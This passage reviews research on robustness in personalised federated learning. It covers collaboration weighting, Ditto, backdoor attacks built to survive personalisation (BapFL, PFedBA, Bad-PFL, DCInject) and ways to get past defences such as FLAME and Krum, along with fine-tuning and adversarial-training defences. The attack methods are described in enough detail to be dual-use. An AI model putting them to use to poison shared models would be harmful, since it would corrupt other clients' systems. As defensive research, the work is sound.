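A real client does not know f, G² or its distance from the others. Allouah and colleagues chose the best λ in hindsight, by comparing results across many values. A client could similarly train with several values of λ and test each model on its own held-out data, which attackers cannot alter. These tests would reveal an inaccurate model, but not a backdoor.

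Choosing λ this way requires a separate training run for each candidate, because the gradients that others send depend on the client's current model. Even one run requires far more computation and communication than federated averaging. If 100 clients train the 4.19 million adapter parameters from the earlier example, each client computes 100 gradients per round, one for every personalised model, and uploads about 840 MB instead of 8.4 MB. At 1 MB per second, the upload takes 14 minutes instead of 8.4 seconds. The robust aggregation rule also has to run 100 times per round. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not communication-efficient and use it mainly to study what collaboration can achieve.

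In mean estimation, a client can estimate λ* with less computation. The squared distance between its own average and F is, in expectation, roughly the denominator of λ*, with the rule's actual error in place of the worst-case error. The client can therefore divide σ²/m by this squared distance to estimate λ*, without knowing f or the heterogeneity. The estimate would be very noisy for a single number, but much of the noise averages out over a long vector.

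Other methods adjust collaboration during training. In the algorithm of Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients*, client i decides at each step how much to rely on each client k. The weight increases with

1 − ‖gₖ − gᵢ‖²/‖gᵢ‖²,

where gᵢ and gₖ are the two clients' gradients at client i's current model, and it is zero if this quantity is negative. Client i therefore ignores anyone whose gradient differs from its own by more than the length of its own. As its model improves, gᵢ shrinks and fewer clients qualify, so client i moves towards learning alone.

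Philippenko and colleagues analysed only honest clients, but their rule should also constrain malicious ones. Any gradient that passes the test is at an angle of less than 90° to gᵢ, so a small enough step along it lowers client i's loss. However, clients collaborate because they know their own gradients only approximately, and an attacker can exploit that uncertainty.

Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues (2025), in *Whom to Trust?*, present FedMosaic, in which clients exchange predicted labels for a shared set of unlabelled public examples instead of model parameters. The server combines the predictions, giving more weight to clients that report more confidence. Each client then trains on its private data plus λ times the loss on the public examples, where

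λ = exp(−(public loss − private loss)/private loss).

λ is 1 when the two losses are equal, 0.37 when the public loss is twice the private loss, and 0.05 when it is four times as large. In one image-classification test, each client sent about 15 KB per round instead of 2.6 MB. When Abourayya and colleagues made the public examples less representative, accuracy never fell below that of local training. However, all their clients were honest. A malicious client could report high confidence in wrong labels, and a client that trained on those labels would then have a lower public loss and so a higher λ.

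### Ditto's claim about robustness and fairness

The idea that personalisation is a defence goes back to Ditto, in which each client trains a personalised model with a penalty on its distance from the shared one. Li and colleagues argued that when all clients use one model, robustness conflicts with fairness, by which they mean that accuracy varies little across honest clients. Methods that promote fairness give more weight to clients on which the model performs badly, and these can include malicious clients with corrupted data. Robust rules tend to discard unusual clients, including honest ones. With personalised models, a client with unusual data can adapt the shared model to that data, and any client can move its own model away from a corrupted shared model.

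Ditto was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the strongest robust baseline, averaged over the datasets and attacks tested. Without attackers, it was 5 points more accurate than TERM, a method designed for fairness, and reduced the variance across clients by about 10%. Ditto compares less favourably with learning alone. The table gives average accuracy on honest clients for Fashion-MNIST and for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

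| | One shared model | Learning alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| 80% of clients have wrong labels | 75.3% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| 50% of clients send scaled-up malicious updates | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| FEMNIST, no attack | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| 80% of clients have wrong labels | 57.4% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
| 20% of clients send scaled-up malicious updates | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

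On FEMNIST, clients using Ditto benefited greatly from collaboration when nobody attacked, and they kept some of that benefit when most clients had wrong labels. Under the strongest attacks, they did no better than they would have by training alone. Ditto still protected them when the shared model collapsed, but training alone would have done the same.

These tests combined Ditto with plain averaging, but Ditto can do better with a robust aggregation rule. When 10% of FEMNIST clients sent scaled-up updates, limiting the length of updates gave 79.5% accuracy, Ditto alone gave 69.5% and using both gave 81.3%. When 20% did, limiting the length gave only 6.1%, Ditto alone 65.0% and both 67.2%. Personalisation is therefore most useful as a second defence for when the aggregation rule fails.

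Clients in these experiments chose λ using their own validation data, but Li and colleagues assumed that each client could tell whether the attack was strong, and gave it a lower range of values to choose from if so. Clients with very few validation examples used a fixed value, which also depended on the strength of the attack.

Ditto's theory is more optimistic about attackers than that of Allouah and colleagues. For estimating a mean, Li and colleagues derive the best penalty as

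λ* = (σ²/m)·n / [nσ_h² + (f/(n − 1))·(σ_a² − σ_h²)],

where σ_a is the standard deviation of the malicious clients' true means. Ditto's λ can take any value from zero upwards, and in this problem it gives the shared model a weight of λ/(1 + λ). With the default numbers above and no attackers, that weight is 0.74, the same as in the other formula. Adding 100 attackers with σ_a = 20, ten times the honest spread, lowers it only to 0.73, whereas the other formula gives 0.59. The reason is that Ditto's attackers scatter at random around the same centre as the honest clients, so their errors largely cancel in the average. Attackers who coordinate can all push in one direction. Allouah and colleagues make a similar objection, that Ditto's theory covers only linear regression and random Gaussian noise.

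Ditto adds much less overhead, however, because it needs no extra messages. If a client takes as many steps on its personalised model as on the shared one, its computation doubles. Tuning also takes less work because the shared model does not depend on the personalised ones. A client could train three personalised models with different λ against the same shared model and keep the best, which would triple the extra steps but add no traffic.

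### What later comparisons support

*Motley* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark paper that shares two authors with Ditto, says it is still unclear how important personalisation is for realistic applications. Tests by Abourayya and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how clients differ. When clients had the same ten kinds of object in different visual styles, such as sketches and photographs, Ditto beat local training on all six styles in the DomainNet dataset. When each client also had only two of the ten kinds, local training reached 84.6% and Ditto 81.5%. On the smaller Office-10 dataset, the figures were 86.8% and 80.6%. A client can easily learn to tell two kinds of object apart alone. There were no malicious clients in these tests, so the loss came from collaboration itself. Since Ditto with λ = 0 is the same as learning alone, λ was most likely too high.

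Clients can also limit what they need to agree on. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), each client fits a private head, as in FedRep, and the server robustly aggregates only the updates to the shared layers. If one representation can serve every honest client, their updates to it become more alike as training proceeds, even though their heads differ. Toso and colleagues prove that the persistent error of order κG² then disappears. The remaining errors shrink with more rounds or more data per client.

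The proof assumes that training starts close to the right representation, that each client fits its head exactly and draws fresh data every round, and that κ is small enough. One of the remaining errors is proportional to κp/τ, where p is the number of shared parameters and τ is the number of examples each client uses per round. With 4.19 million parameters and 1,000 examples, p/τ is about 4,200, so the guarantee means little for a model of that size.

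In a CIFAR-10 test by Toso and colleagues, each client had two of the ten classes, and each round included 50 honest and five malicious clients. Under the mimic attack, accuracy rose from 46.4% with one robust shared model to 88.5% with private heads. On FEMNIST, it rose from 70.3% to 92.4%. These comparisons do not include clients that learn alone, which can do well when each has only two classes. In a CIFAR-10 test by Abourayya and colleagues, also with two classes per client, local training reached 88.0%. That test divided the data among 15 clients instead of 100, so each had more examples, and local training would probably do worse with 100. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 42-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from collaboration and how much from letting each client specialise in its two classes.

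## Does personalisation protect against backdoors, and do added defences hold?

Tests on a client's own data do not reveal a backdoor, so it would help if personalisation removed backdoors as a side effect. In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) were the first to test this in detail, with encouraging results. They ran 600 experiments with four attacks and six personalisation methods, and found that methods sharing only part of the model resisted backdoors, while those sharing the whole model mostly did not.

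The four attacks used different triggers. BadNet puts a small grid in a corner of the image, Blended lays a faint cartoon cat over the whole image, and SIG adds a wave pattern. The edge-case attack uses rare real images, such as photographs of one airline's planes, with wrong labels. When ResNet-18, a common image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-10 by federated averaging, Blended succeeded on 97.5% of images, compared with 95.6% under Ditto. It succeeded on less than 20% under FedRep and FedBN, which keep the head and the normalisation layers private, respectively, and accuracy on ordinary images did not suffer.

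Of the methods with full sharing, only pFedMe looked more resistant. Qin and colleagues attribute this to its clients rarely updating the shared model, which gives an attacker fewer chances to plant a backdoor. When they increased local passes over the data from three to six, the attack success rate rose by 15%.

The attacker in these experiments was weak. It was a single malicious client that took part in every tenth round and could change its training data but not the training procedure or the update.

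FedRep's shared layers had also learned the trigger. Qin and colleagues plotted how those layers represented images from several clients, and most of the images with the trigger formed their own cluster. The honest clients' private heads had never learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's label. FedBN's protection depended on clients having different data, although this heterogeneity makes robust aggregation less accurate. When clients' data were similar, their normalisation layers were too, and on ResNet-18 the protection disappeared.

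### Why ordinary backdoors fade

In *Bad-PFL*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured three factors that limit how well backdoors carry over to personalised models. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients per round. Their attacks included Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change.

With full sharing, the backdoor reaches a personalised model mainly through the penalty that keeps it close to the shared model. Across three methods with this penalty, the Neurotoxin attack succeeded on average 93% of the time on the shared model and 73% on the personalised models. When Fan and colleagues removed the penalty, success on the personalised models fell to 12%, about the rate expected from a clean model with ten classes. When they strengthened the penalty on the parameters that mattered most to the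 trigger, success rose to 91%.

With partial sharing, the private layers do not adapt to the trigger. Neurotoxin succeeded 59% of the time with FedBN and 28% with FedRep. When Fan and colleagues trained only the private layers for 15 steps on a mixture of clean and triggered images, success rose to 97% and 99%. The same training left success at about 11% in models that had not been attacked, so the backdoor was already in the shared layers. A real attacker could not train the private layers this way, because that requires access to an honest client's private training.

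Honest training also dilutes a backdoor over time, especially if malicious clients take part only occasionally. When the number of malicious clients fell from ten to one, Neurotoxin's success with FedBN dropped from 92% to 68% if all clients had similar data, and by nearly 50 points from a lower starting level if their data differed. Fine-tuning on clean data after training had a similar effect. After 45 steps, attack success with FedBN fell from 59% to 18%.

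Qin and colleagues had found that fine-tuning did not help, even after 50 passes over a client's data. The difference may be because they started from a fully shared model, in which every layer had already learned the backdoor.

### Attacks designed for personalised models

Researchers later found several ways around these obstacles. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacks FedPer, which resembles FedRep but trains the shared layers and the private head at the same time. In an ordinary attack, the malicious client's head learns to give triggered images the wrong label, which makes it unlike any honest client's head. The shared layers then learn to produce a representation that only the malicious head misclassifies.

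In the BapFL attack, a malicious client first trains its shared layers and head on clean images, so its head stays similar to those of honest clients. It then adds random noise to the head, freezes it, and trains only the shared layers on triggered images. Because the noise changes at every step, the shared layers must learn to represent triggered images in a way that makes many slightly different heads assign them to the target class. The attack succeeded on 94.21% of images in MNIST (handwritten digits), 80.93% in Fashion-MNIST and 58.89% in CIFAR-10. An attack that only changed the training data reached 14% on MNIST.

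These figures come from conditions that favour the attacker, with two malicious clients among the five in every round. With one malicious client per round, the figures were still 90%, 74% and 54% on the three datasets. Attacking only every 16th round was much less effective unless the attackers also scaled up their updates.

BapFL also worked less well when clients' data differed strongly. Studies usually control this difference with a parameter α, and lower values divide the data more unevenly. At α = 0.5, some clients have only one or two images of certain classes. When Ye and colleagues lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1, BapFL's success rate fell to 47% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. Private heads therefore still gave some protection to clients with very unusual data.

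Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, changed the trigger instead. In their attack, PFedBA, the trigger is a patch in a fixed place, and the attacker optimises the colours inside it. The attacker looks for the patch Δ that minimises

Σ ‖∇ℓ(x with Δ, target label) − ∇ℓ(x, true label)‖,

where the sum runs over the malicious clients' images and both gradients are taken at the current shared model. If the two gradients are close, a step that improves the model on clean images also strengthens the backdoor. An honest client that personalises the model on clean data then reinforces the trigger instead of diluting it. Before the first attack, the attacker also tunes the patch so that it already pushes the clean model towards the target label, which means that the weights need to change less.

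Lyu and colleagues tested the PFedBA backdoor attack on ten personalisation methods and four datasets, with ten malicious clients among 100. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all of them. On Fashion-MNIST, its success rate was 97% with FedBN and 93% with FedRep, compared with 50% and 29% for a fixed, unoptimised patch.

Bad-PFL, an attack by Fan and colleagues, makes a different trigger for every image. A small neural network generates a faint pattern that makes the shared model predict the target class. The attacker then adds noise that hides features of the true class. Neither part changes any colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 255, so people can hardly see the trigger. On CIFAR-10, Bad-PFL succeeded 82% of the time with FedBN and 98% with FedRep. FedRep had protected best against older attacks, but all its clients use the same feature extractor, so a pattern that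 works on one client's model tends to work on the others.

In *DCInject*, Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) use a trigger that needs no optimisation. They convert the image to frequencies, remove part of the zero-frequency component, which sets the overall brightness, and add random noise to other frequencies. This alters statistics of the whole image, which they argue personalisation tends to preserve. With FedBN, the attack succeeded on 96.8% of CIFAR-10 images and on all images in a traffic-sign dataset. It did equally well on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, so strong differences between clients did not protect against it.

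### Conflicting results for simple triggers

In the tests by Birhan and colleagues, plain BadNet also succeeded 94.9% of the time with FedBN, which is hard to reconcile with the original finding. The next table compares simple fixed triggers in four studies that each divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with α = 0.5 and used ten clients per round.

| Study | Malicious clients | Attack | Success with FedBN |
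|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | One, in every tenth round | Four triggers, including BadNet | Below 20% |
| Fan and colleagues | 10 of 100 | Patch split among attackers | 31% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 10 of 100 | Fixed patch | 44% |
| Birhan and colleagues | 10 of 100 | BadNet | 95% |

With ten malicious clients among 100, an average of one took part in each round, so the later studies had about ten times as many poisoned updates as Qin and colleagues did. This could explain why the first figure is the lowest, but not why the other three range from 31% to 95%. That range probably reflects details such as the form of the trigger and the share of training images that carried it.

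*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found similar inconsistencies across research on federated backdoors. Some studies let attackers join one round, others every few rounds, and others every round for a long period. Whether malicious clients share one dataset also had a large effect, but most studies had ignored it.

Some backdoor results came from programming errors. Most implementations add the trigger after preprocessing, although a real attacker can alter only the original image. The code for A3FL, an attack with an optimised trigger, allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker when Dao and colleagues corrected this. Their toolkit runs 14 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions and includes language tasks with tens of thousands of clients. However, it tests backdoors in one shared model, so it cannot show how many survive personalisation.

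Three different optimised attacks defeated partial sharing in separate studies, so the evidence against it as a defence is still strong. The attacks' exact success rates are much less certain.

### Is there anything in the weights to remove?

Fan and colleagues give a reason why cleaning a model may not remove a backdoor. If the trigger consists of the features the model uses to recognise aeroplanes, for example, training on clean data will keep reinforcing the connection between trigger and label. A model that lost this connection would get worse at recognising real aeroplanes.

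The tests covered three methods that clients can use after training, all of which involve further training on clean data. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to attend to the same parts of an image as the copy. I-BAU searches for changes to the input that could act as triggers and trains the model to ignore them. The table gives the results for FedBN on CIFAR-10.

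| | Neurotoxin success | Bad-PFL success | Accuracy after Bad-PFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 59% | 82% | 80.7% |
| Fine-tuning, 45 steps | 18% | 80% | 82.2% |
| NAD | 52% | 76% | 76.8% |
| I-BAU | 51% | 75% | 77.8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of Neurotoxin's backdoor but almost none of Bad-PFL's. With FedRep, 45 steps of fine-tuning lowered Bad-PFL's success rate only from 98% to 97%. Neural Cleanse, which scans for labels that are suspiciously easy to trigger, gave Bad-PFL's target label a score of 2.2, compared with an average of 1.9 for ordinary labels and between 4.9 and 5.8 for the target labels of three other attacks.

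Fan and colleagues also tested whether the generated pattern contains features of the target class. They trained a new model from scratch after adding disruptive noise to all training images of that class. Its accuracy on the class was 6.7%, compared with 80.3% for a normally trained model. When they added the generated pattern to the same noisy images, accuracy rose to 39.1%. The pattern therefore contains some real features of the class, though accuracy remained well below that of the normally trained model.

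This supports the argument but does not show how much the attack depends on poisoning. Some results suggest that the attack does depend on it. When the server aggregated with the coordinate-wise median, Bad-PFL's success fell from 82% to 51% with FedBN and from 98% to 77% with FedRep. Its success was also lower with ten malicious clients among 200 (86%) than with 20 (98%). However, one malicious client among 100 was enough for 94% success.

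Fan and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to apply the trigger to a model trained without malicious clients. This control matters because the trigger closely resembles an adversarial example. The attacker computes the disruptive noise by moving every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's error, a standard way to fool an honestly trained model. The generated pattern is also an input change optimised to mislead the model. If the trigger worked nearly as well on an honestly trained model, there would be no backdoor to remove, and clients would need adversarial training instead. If it worked much less well, the malicious clients must have changed something in the weights, and a better cleaning method might still find it.

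PFedBA seems to be in between. Fan and colleagues tested a defence that reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to forget it. With FedRep, this left PFedBA with an attack success rate of 32% and Bad-PFL with 92%. PFedBA uses the same patch on every image, so its trigger is easier to reconstruct.

### What clients can do after training

Qin and colleagues based a defence, Simple-Tuning, on their explanation of FedRep's resistance. After federated training, each client replaces the head with a randomly initialised one and trains it for ten passes over its own data, keeping all other layers frozen. If the backdoor relied on a link in the old head between the trigger's representation and a label, replacing the head removes that link.

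Resetting the model's head and retraining it on each client's data lowered the success rate of the Blended backdoor attack from 97.5% to 47.2% on ResNet-18 trained by federated averaging, and from 76.7% to 13.8% on a smaller network. Accuracy on clean images rose by three percentage points on ResNet-18 because the new heads fitted each client's data. Training the old head further without resetting it did not help, and Blended still succeeded 97.4% of the time on ResNet-18.

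Simple-Tuning adds little computation. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, a client took part in about 100 of the 1,000 rounds and made two passes over its data each time, or about 200 passes in all. Simple-Tuning adds ten more, which are faster because the client does not update the frozen layers. The client can also compute those layers' outputs once and reuse them. The method requires no extra messages, and the server does not need any data.

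A new head does not help if the shared layers already represent a triggered image as a member of the target class, because any head that learns to recognise the class correctly will also accept the triggered image. BapFL trains the shared layers to represent triggered images this way. In tests by Ye and colleagues on MNIST, Simple-Tuning lowered BapFL's success rate only from 94% to 89%. Bad-PFL also kept a success rate of 89% on CIFAR-10, while PFedBA's fell to 42%.

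### What the server can filter out

FLAME is a server-side defence designed against backdoors. In each round, the server groups updates by the angles between them and discards those outside the main group, to remove updates that point in an unusual direction. To limit very large updates, it shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median to the median length. It then averages the updates and adds random noise to the result, to cover any traces a few attackers leave.

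Lyu and colleagues tested FLAME, MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and DnC, which discards the updates that lie furthest out along the direction in which updates vary most. The table gives attack success rates on Fashion-MNIST for PFedBA and for a fixed patch.

| | Fixed patch, FedBN | PFedBA, FedBN | Fixed patch, FedRep | PFedBA, FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50% | 97% | 29% | 93% |
| MultiKrum | 11% | 98% | 23% | 92% |
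| Trimmed mean | 25% | 97% | 16% | 89% |
| DnC | 27% | 98% | 21% | 92% |
| FLAME | 10% | 96% | 23% | 87% |

The defences worked reasonably well against the fixed patch, especially with FedBN, where FLAME reduced the attack's success rate to that of a clean model. They made almost no difference to PFedBA. Its gradients resemble honest ones, so its malicious updates do too, and filters are designed to detect updates that differ.

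The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the server's defence, but an attacker can do so by adding a constraint aimed at it. Ye and colleagues found that MultiKrum reduced BapFL's success rate on MNIST from 94% to 9%. When they made the attackers keep their poisoned weights within a distance of 0.01 from the weights that clean training would have given, the success rate rose back to 71%.

FLTrust, which scores updates against the server's own clean data, did not stop PFedBA either. Lyu and colleagues report attack success rates above 70% against FLTrust and two other defences. One trains many models on random groups of clients and takes a vote, and the other tries to rebuild a clean model from the training history.

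How much a defence lowers accuracy varies a lot between studies. Without an attack, FLAME lowered FedBN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 92.3% to 89.7%. MultiKrum lowered accuracy by less than a point with FedBN on CIFAR-10 in tests by Lyu and colleagues, but by about 14 points under attack in tests by Fan and colleagues. Fan and colleagues write that their MultiKrum kept the five updates with the highest distance scores, whereas the normal rule keeps those with the lowest. If this is not an error in the text, it could explain much of the loss.

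Fan and colleagues also tried a rule that uses only the sign of each aggregated value. It was the only aggregation rule that reduced Bad-PFL's success rate to about 20%, but the models' accuracy fell to between 31% and 35%.

### Combining filters with fine-tuning

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that these defences fail for a common reason, and that combining the right two defences would prevent this failure. They describe an attack by its deviation δ, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. A larger deviation produces a stronger backdoor but makes the attack easier to detect.

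Fenaux and colleagues call filters and robust aggregation rules the anvil. These defences stop every attack with a deviation above some value δ₁. The hammer is their name for methods that remove backdoors from the finished model by training it a little on clean data, and these succeed below some value δ₂. Used alone, the anvil leaves the server open to small deviations, and the hammer leaves it open to large ones. A server that uses both is open only to deviations between δ₂ and δ₁, and there are none if δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that a pair of defences meeting this condition exists, and they support this with experiments rather than a proof.

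To show that single defences leave a gap, they assume a very powerful attacker, who knows the server's rule and sees all honest updates before sending any. Against a limit on length, the attacker scales each update to exactly that limit. Against Krum, the attacker starts from a strongly backdoored update w_m and the honest average w_b and considers the points

αw_m + (1 − α)w_b.

The attacker simulates Krum for different values of α and uses the largest value whose update Krum still selects. To counter fine-tuning, the attacker scales up the updates throughout training until removing the backdoor would also ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

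Fenaux and colleagues designed such attacks on 13 defences and tested them on seven. The table gives the main results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Multi-Metrics is a filter that scores updates on three distance measures at once. Median of means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of the group averages. Clipped super-fine-tuning (CSFT), their own removal method, trains the model on the server's clean data with a learning rate that changes in phases, and limits the size of each gradient to keep training stable.

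| Defence | Malicious clients needed, of 20 | Success with that number | Success with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on length | 1 | 90% | 100% |
| Krum | 1 | 97% | 100% |
| CSFT alone | 1 | 87% | 99% |
| Median of means | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 2 | 56% | 98% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99% | 99% |

FLAME already combines several methods, but Fenaux and colleagues argue that several malicious clients with small deviations can get past all of them. Its grouping and shortening both target large deviations, and its noise works only against a small number of attackers. Of the six defences they did not test, they expect similar results for four, because these work on the same principles as Krum and Multi-Metrics. The other two each include a part that they had already broken.

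Three combinations of defences held in every setting tested: FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics, each followed by CSFT. Each of these defences had failed when used alone. In combination, an update small enough to pass the filter leaves a backdoor that fine-tuning can erase, while an update strong enough to survive fine-tuning is caught by the filter. This is better evidence than most defences have, because the attacker knew everything about the system.

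### Would the combination protect personalised models?

The combined defence protects one shared model, and the theory assumes that all honest clients' data come from the same distribution. If they do not, a filter that keeps honest clients with unusual data must also let through larger deviations, which raises δ₁. Fine-tuning probably suffers too, because it pulls the model towards the server's clean data and can erase what the model learned from these clients along with a backdoor. If the server fine-tunes more gently to avoid this, δ₂ falls. The higher δ₁ and lower δ₂ both widen the gap that the combined defence was supposed to close.

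Partial sharing makes it harder for the server to fine-tune the model. In FedRep, the server receives the shared layers but none of the heads, so it does not have a complete model to fine-tune. It could train a head on its own data, but the clients' heads would differ from this one and might work less well with the fine-tuned layers.

Triggers made of natural features are a more basic difficulty. According to the theory, a smaller deviation brings the fine-tuned model closer to one trained only on clean data. This helps against the attack only if the trigger does not work on a clean model. If it does, the attack can succeed with zero deviation, so no value of δ₂ rules it out.

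Some evidence suggests that an attack like Bad-PFL could defeat one pair of defences that remains unbeaten. In tests by Fan and colleagues with FedRep, Bad-PFL succeeded 91% of the time against Multi-Metrics and, in a separate test, 97% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. These are weaker versions of the two defences in the pair. CSFT, which is one of the pair, changes the model more than ordinary fine-tuning does, and a server using both defences would be harder to attack than one using either alone. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that the pair would stop this kind of attack on personalised models.

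### The server's clean data and other costs

The combination needs clean data on the server. Fenaux and colleagues put the amount at 1% to 4% of the total, or 500 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. Each of their 20 clients had about 2,400 images, so they describe the server as equivalent to one more client that everyone trusts. They suggest that the data could come from such a client, from public sources or from users who agree to share theirs. They also note that a server with much more data could train a good model without the clients.

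Whether it is reasonable to expect clean data on the server depends on the application. If 100 clients had 500 images each, the same 2,000 images would equal four clients' data. With a million phones holding equal amounts of data, 1% would be the data of 10,000 users, though fine-tuning may need a certain number of examples rather than a fixed share. Hospitals would have to give one institution patient records that the others trust and that represent them all, and they usually choose federated learning to avoid such transfers. Dao and colleagues consider clean data on the server to conflict with the basic privacy guarantee of federated learning, and they exclude it from their benchmark.

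The next table compares what each defence adds to ordinary training. None of them requires extra messages.

| Defence | Extra computation | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Partial sharing | None beyond the personalisation method itself | None |
| MultiKrum or FLAME | Server compares every pair of updates in each round | None |
| Simple-Tuning | Each client trains a new head once, for about ten passes | Client's own data |
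| Fine-tuning, NAD or I-BAU | Each client trains the whole model further, once | Client's own clean data |
| FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics with CSFT | Pairwise comparisons, plus fine-tuning on the server | 1–4% of all data, clean and held by the server |

In the combined defence, the computation needed for fine-tuning depends on the size of the model and of the clean dataset, but not on the number of clients, which determines how many pairwise comparisons the filter makes. One pass over 2,000 images takes the server about as much computation as one of the 20 clients uses in a pass over its own data. The filter would therefore need more computation than fine-tuning if there were thousands of clients per round, but fine-tuning would need more if there were a few organisations and a large model. In that second case, the server would also need enough memory to train the model instead of only averaging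 updates.

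## What does it cost to harden personalised models against manipulated inputs?

Filtering updates does not stop adversarial examples, because the attacker changes the input and not the model. An attacker who can compute the model's gradients can find such an input in a few steps. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from an input x with the correct label y, the attacker repeats

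x ← Π(x + a · sign(∇ₓℓ(w; x, y))).

Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount a in the direction that increases the loss. Π then brings the image back within a set S of permitted changes, such as those that alter each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255.

Adversarial training, or hardening, runs the same search during training. It looks for the parameters w that solve

min over w of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(w; x + δ, y) ].

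The inner maximisation finds the most harmful permitted change δ to each input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to withstand it.

### The price of the inner search

Each step of the inner search takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With K steps, a batch needs K + 1 of these pairs, K to find δ and one to update the weights, whereas ordinary training needs one. With ten steps, a common choice, training takes about eleven times as much computation. A phone that would normally train for five minutes per round would need 55, though the update it sends would stay the same size.

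Clients can save computation by searching less. *SAFE* (2026), a federated method for brain-computer interfaces, uses a single step because its clients have little computing power. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, while altering only half of the data with ten steps takes about six times as much. However, more steps usually make the model more robust, as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *FedProphet*.

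Hardening also calls for larger models. In the FedProphet tests, a small network reached 66.6% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 54.3% on altered ones (its robust accuracy). A network that needed five times as much memory reached 79.7% and 56.8%. The gap between the two networks was wider on Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 categories. The small network reached 25.6% on ordinary images and 13.5% on altered ones, while the large one reached 46.6% and 19.8%.

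### Attacks from other participants

A participant in federated learning already has the shared model, whereas an outside attacker usually has to train a substitute and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the real one. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan et al., 2022) gives the example of a jointly trained spam filter. A spammer who takes part can adjust messages until they pass their own copy of the filter, then send them to the other clients. Nothing unusual happens during training, so the server has nothing to detect.

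Personalisation should help against manipulated inputs, because the attacker's model then differs from the victim's. Kim and colleagues tested this with FedEM, which treats each client's data as a mixture of a few underlying distributions (three in these tests). The clients jointly train one model per distribution, and each client combines the three models with its own weights. Their defence, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to FedEM. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 40 clients. The outside attacker used a substitute model trained by federated averaging from a different random start.

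| | Ordinary images | Attack by a participant | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Learning alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| One shared model, hardened | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Learning alone, hardened | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Hardening the shared model almost stopped attacks by outsiders, but participants could still mount a strong attack. Personalisation without hardening gave little protection. Combining the two raised accuracy under a participant's attack from 30% to 48%, but lowered accuracy by 14 points on ordinary images and by 15 points under an outsider's attack.

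On datasets of celebrity faces and fake news, pFedDef also resisted attacks by participants better than a hardened shared model did (35% versus 18% on faces, and 52% versus 0% on news), without losing ordinary accuracy. But hardened clients that learned alone did about as well against these attacks, with 35% and 48%. On the news data, they also matched pFedDef's ordinary accuracy, so collaboration brought little benefit there.

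To see why the combination works, Kim and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of two clients' models. Hardening increased the average distance only from 6.8 to 8.8 in the direction of ordinary inputs, but from 4.5 to 32.7 in the direction of adversarial examples. The models still mostly agree on normal images, but an input that crosses one client's boundary is less likely to cross another's.

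This protection may fail against a more determined attacker. Every FedEM client receives all three component models, so an attacker lacks little more than the victim's three mixing weights. When three attackers averaged the input changes they had computed on their own models, they did more damage to FedEM but not to pFedDef. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that pFedDef would withstand an attacker who tries different weights, but they did not test one who first estimates a particular victim's weights. That would bring the attack close to the case of a single shared model.

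When clients used a simpler form of personalisation, fine-tuning a hardened shared model on their own data, their models diverged and became about as robust against attacks from participants as with pFedDef. Fine-tuning also requires clients to train and send only one model, whereas FedEM requires three. However, too many rounds of fine-tuning made the models overfit and reduced their ordinary accuracy.

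*Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) found that differences between clients' data and averaging their models both make adversarial examples transfer less well between centrally trained and federated models. This helps against a malicious client who crafts the examples on a substitute model trained from data, but not against one who crafts them on the shared model itself.

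### Why hardening pushes clients apart

Heterogeneity may hinder transfer, but it also makes adversarial training harder. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* that robust accuracy can drop sharply late in federated training. This did not happen when they trained centrally on the same data.

Their explanation starts with the inner search, in which each client uses its own copy of the model to find harmful changes to inputs. Local training has already pulled that copy towards the client's data, so the resulting examples reflect the same bias, and training on them pulls the model further. Zhu and colleagues found that the distance between each client's parameters and the average grew as they made the adversarial examples stronger. Robust aggregation should also work less well, because its unavoidable error grows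 with the spread of honest updates.

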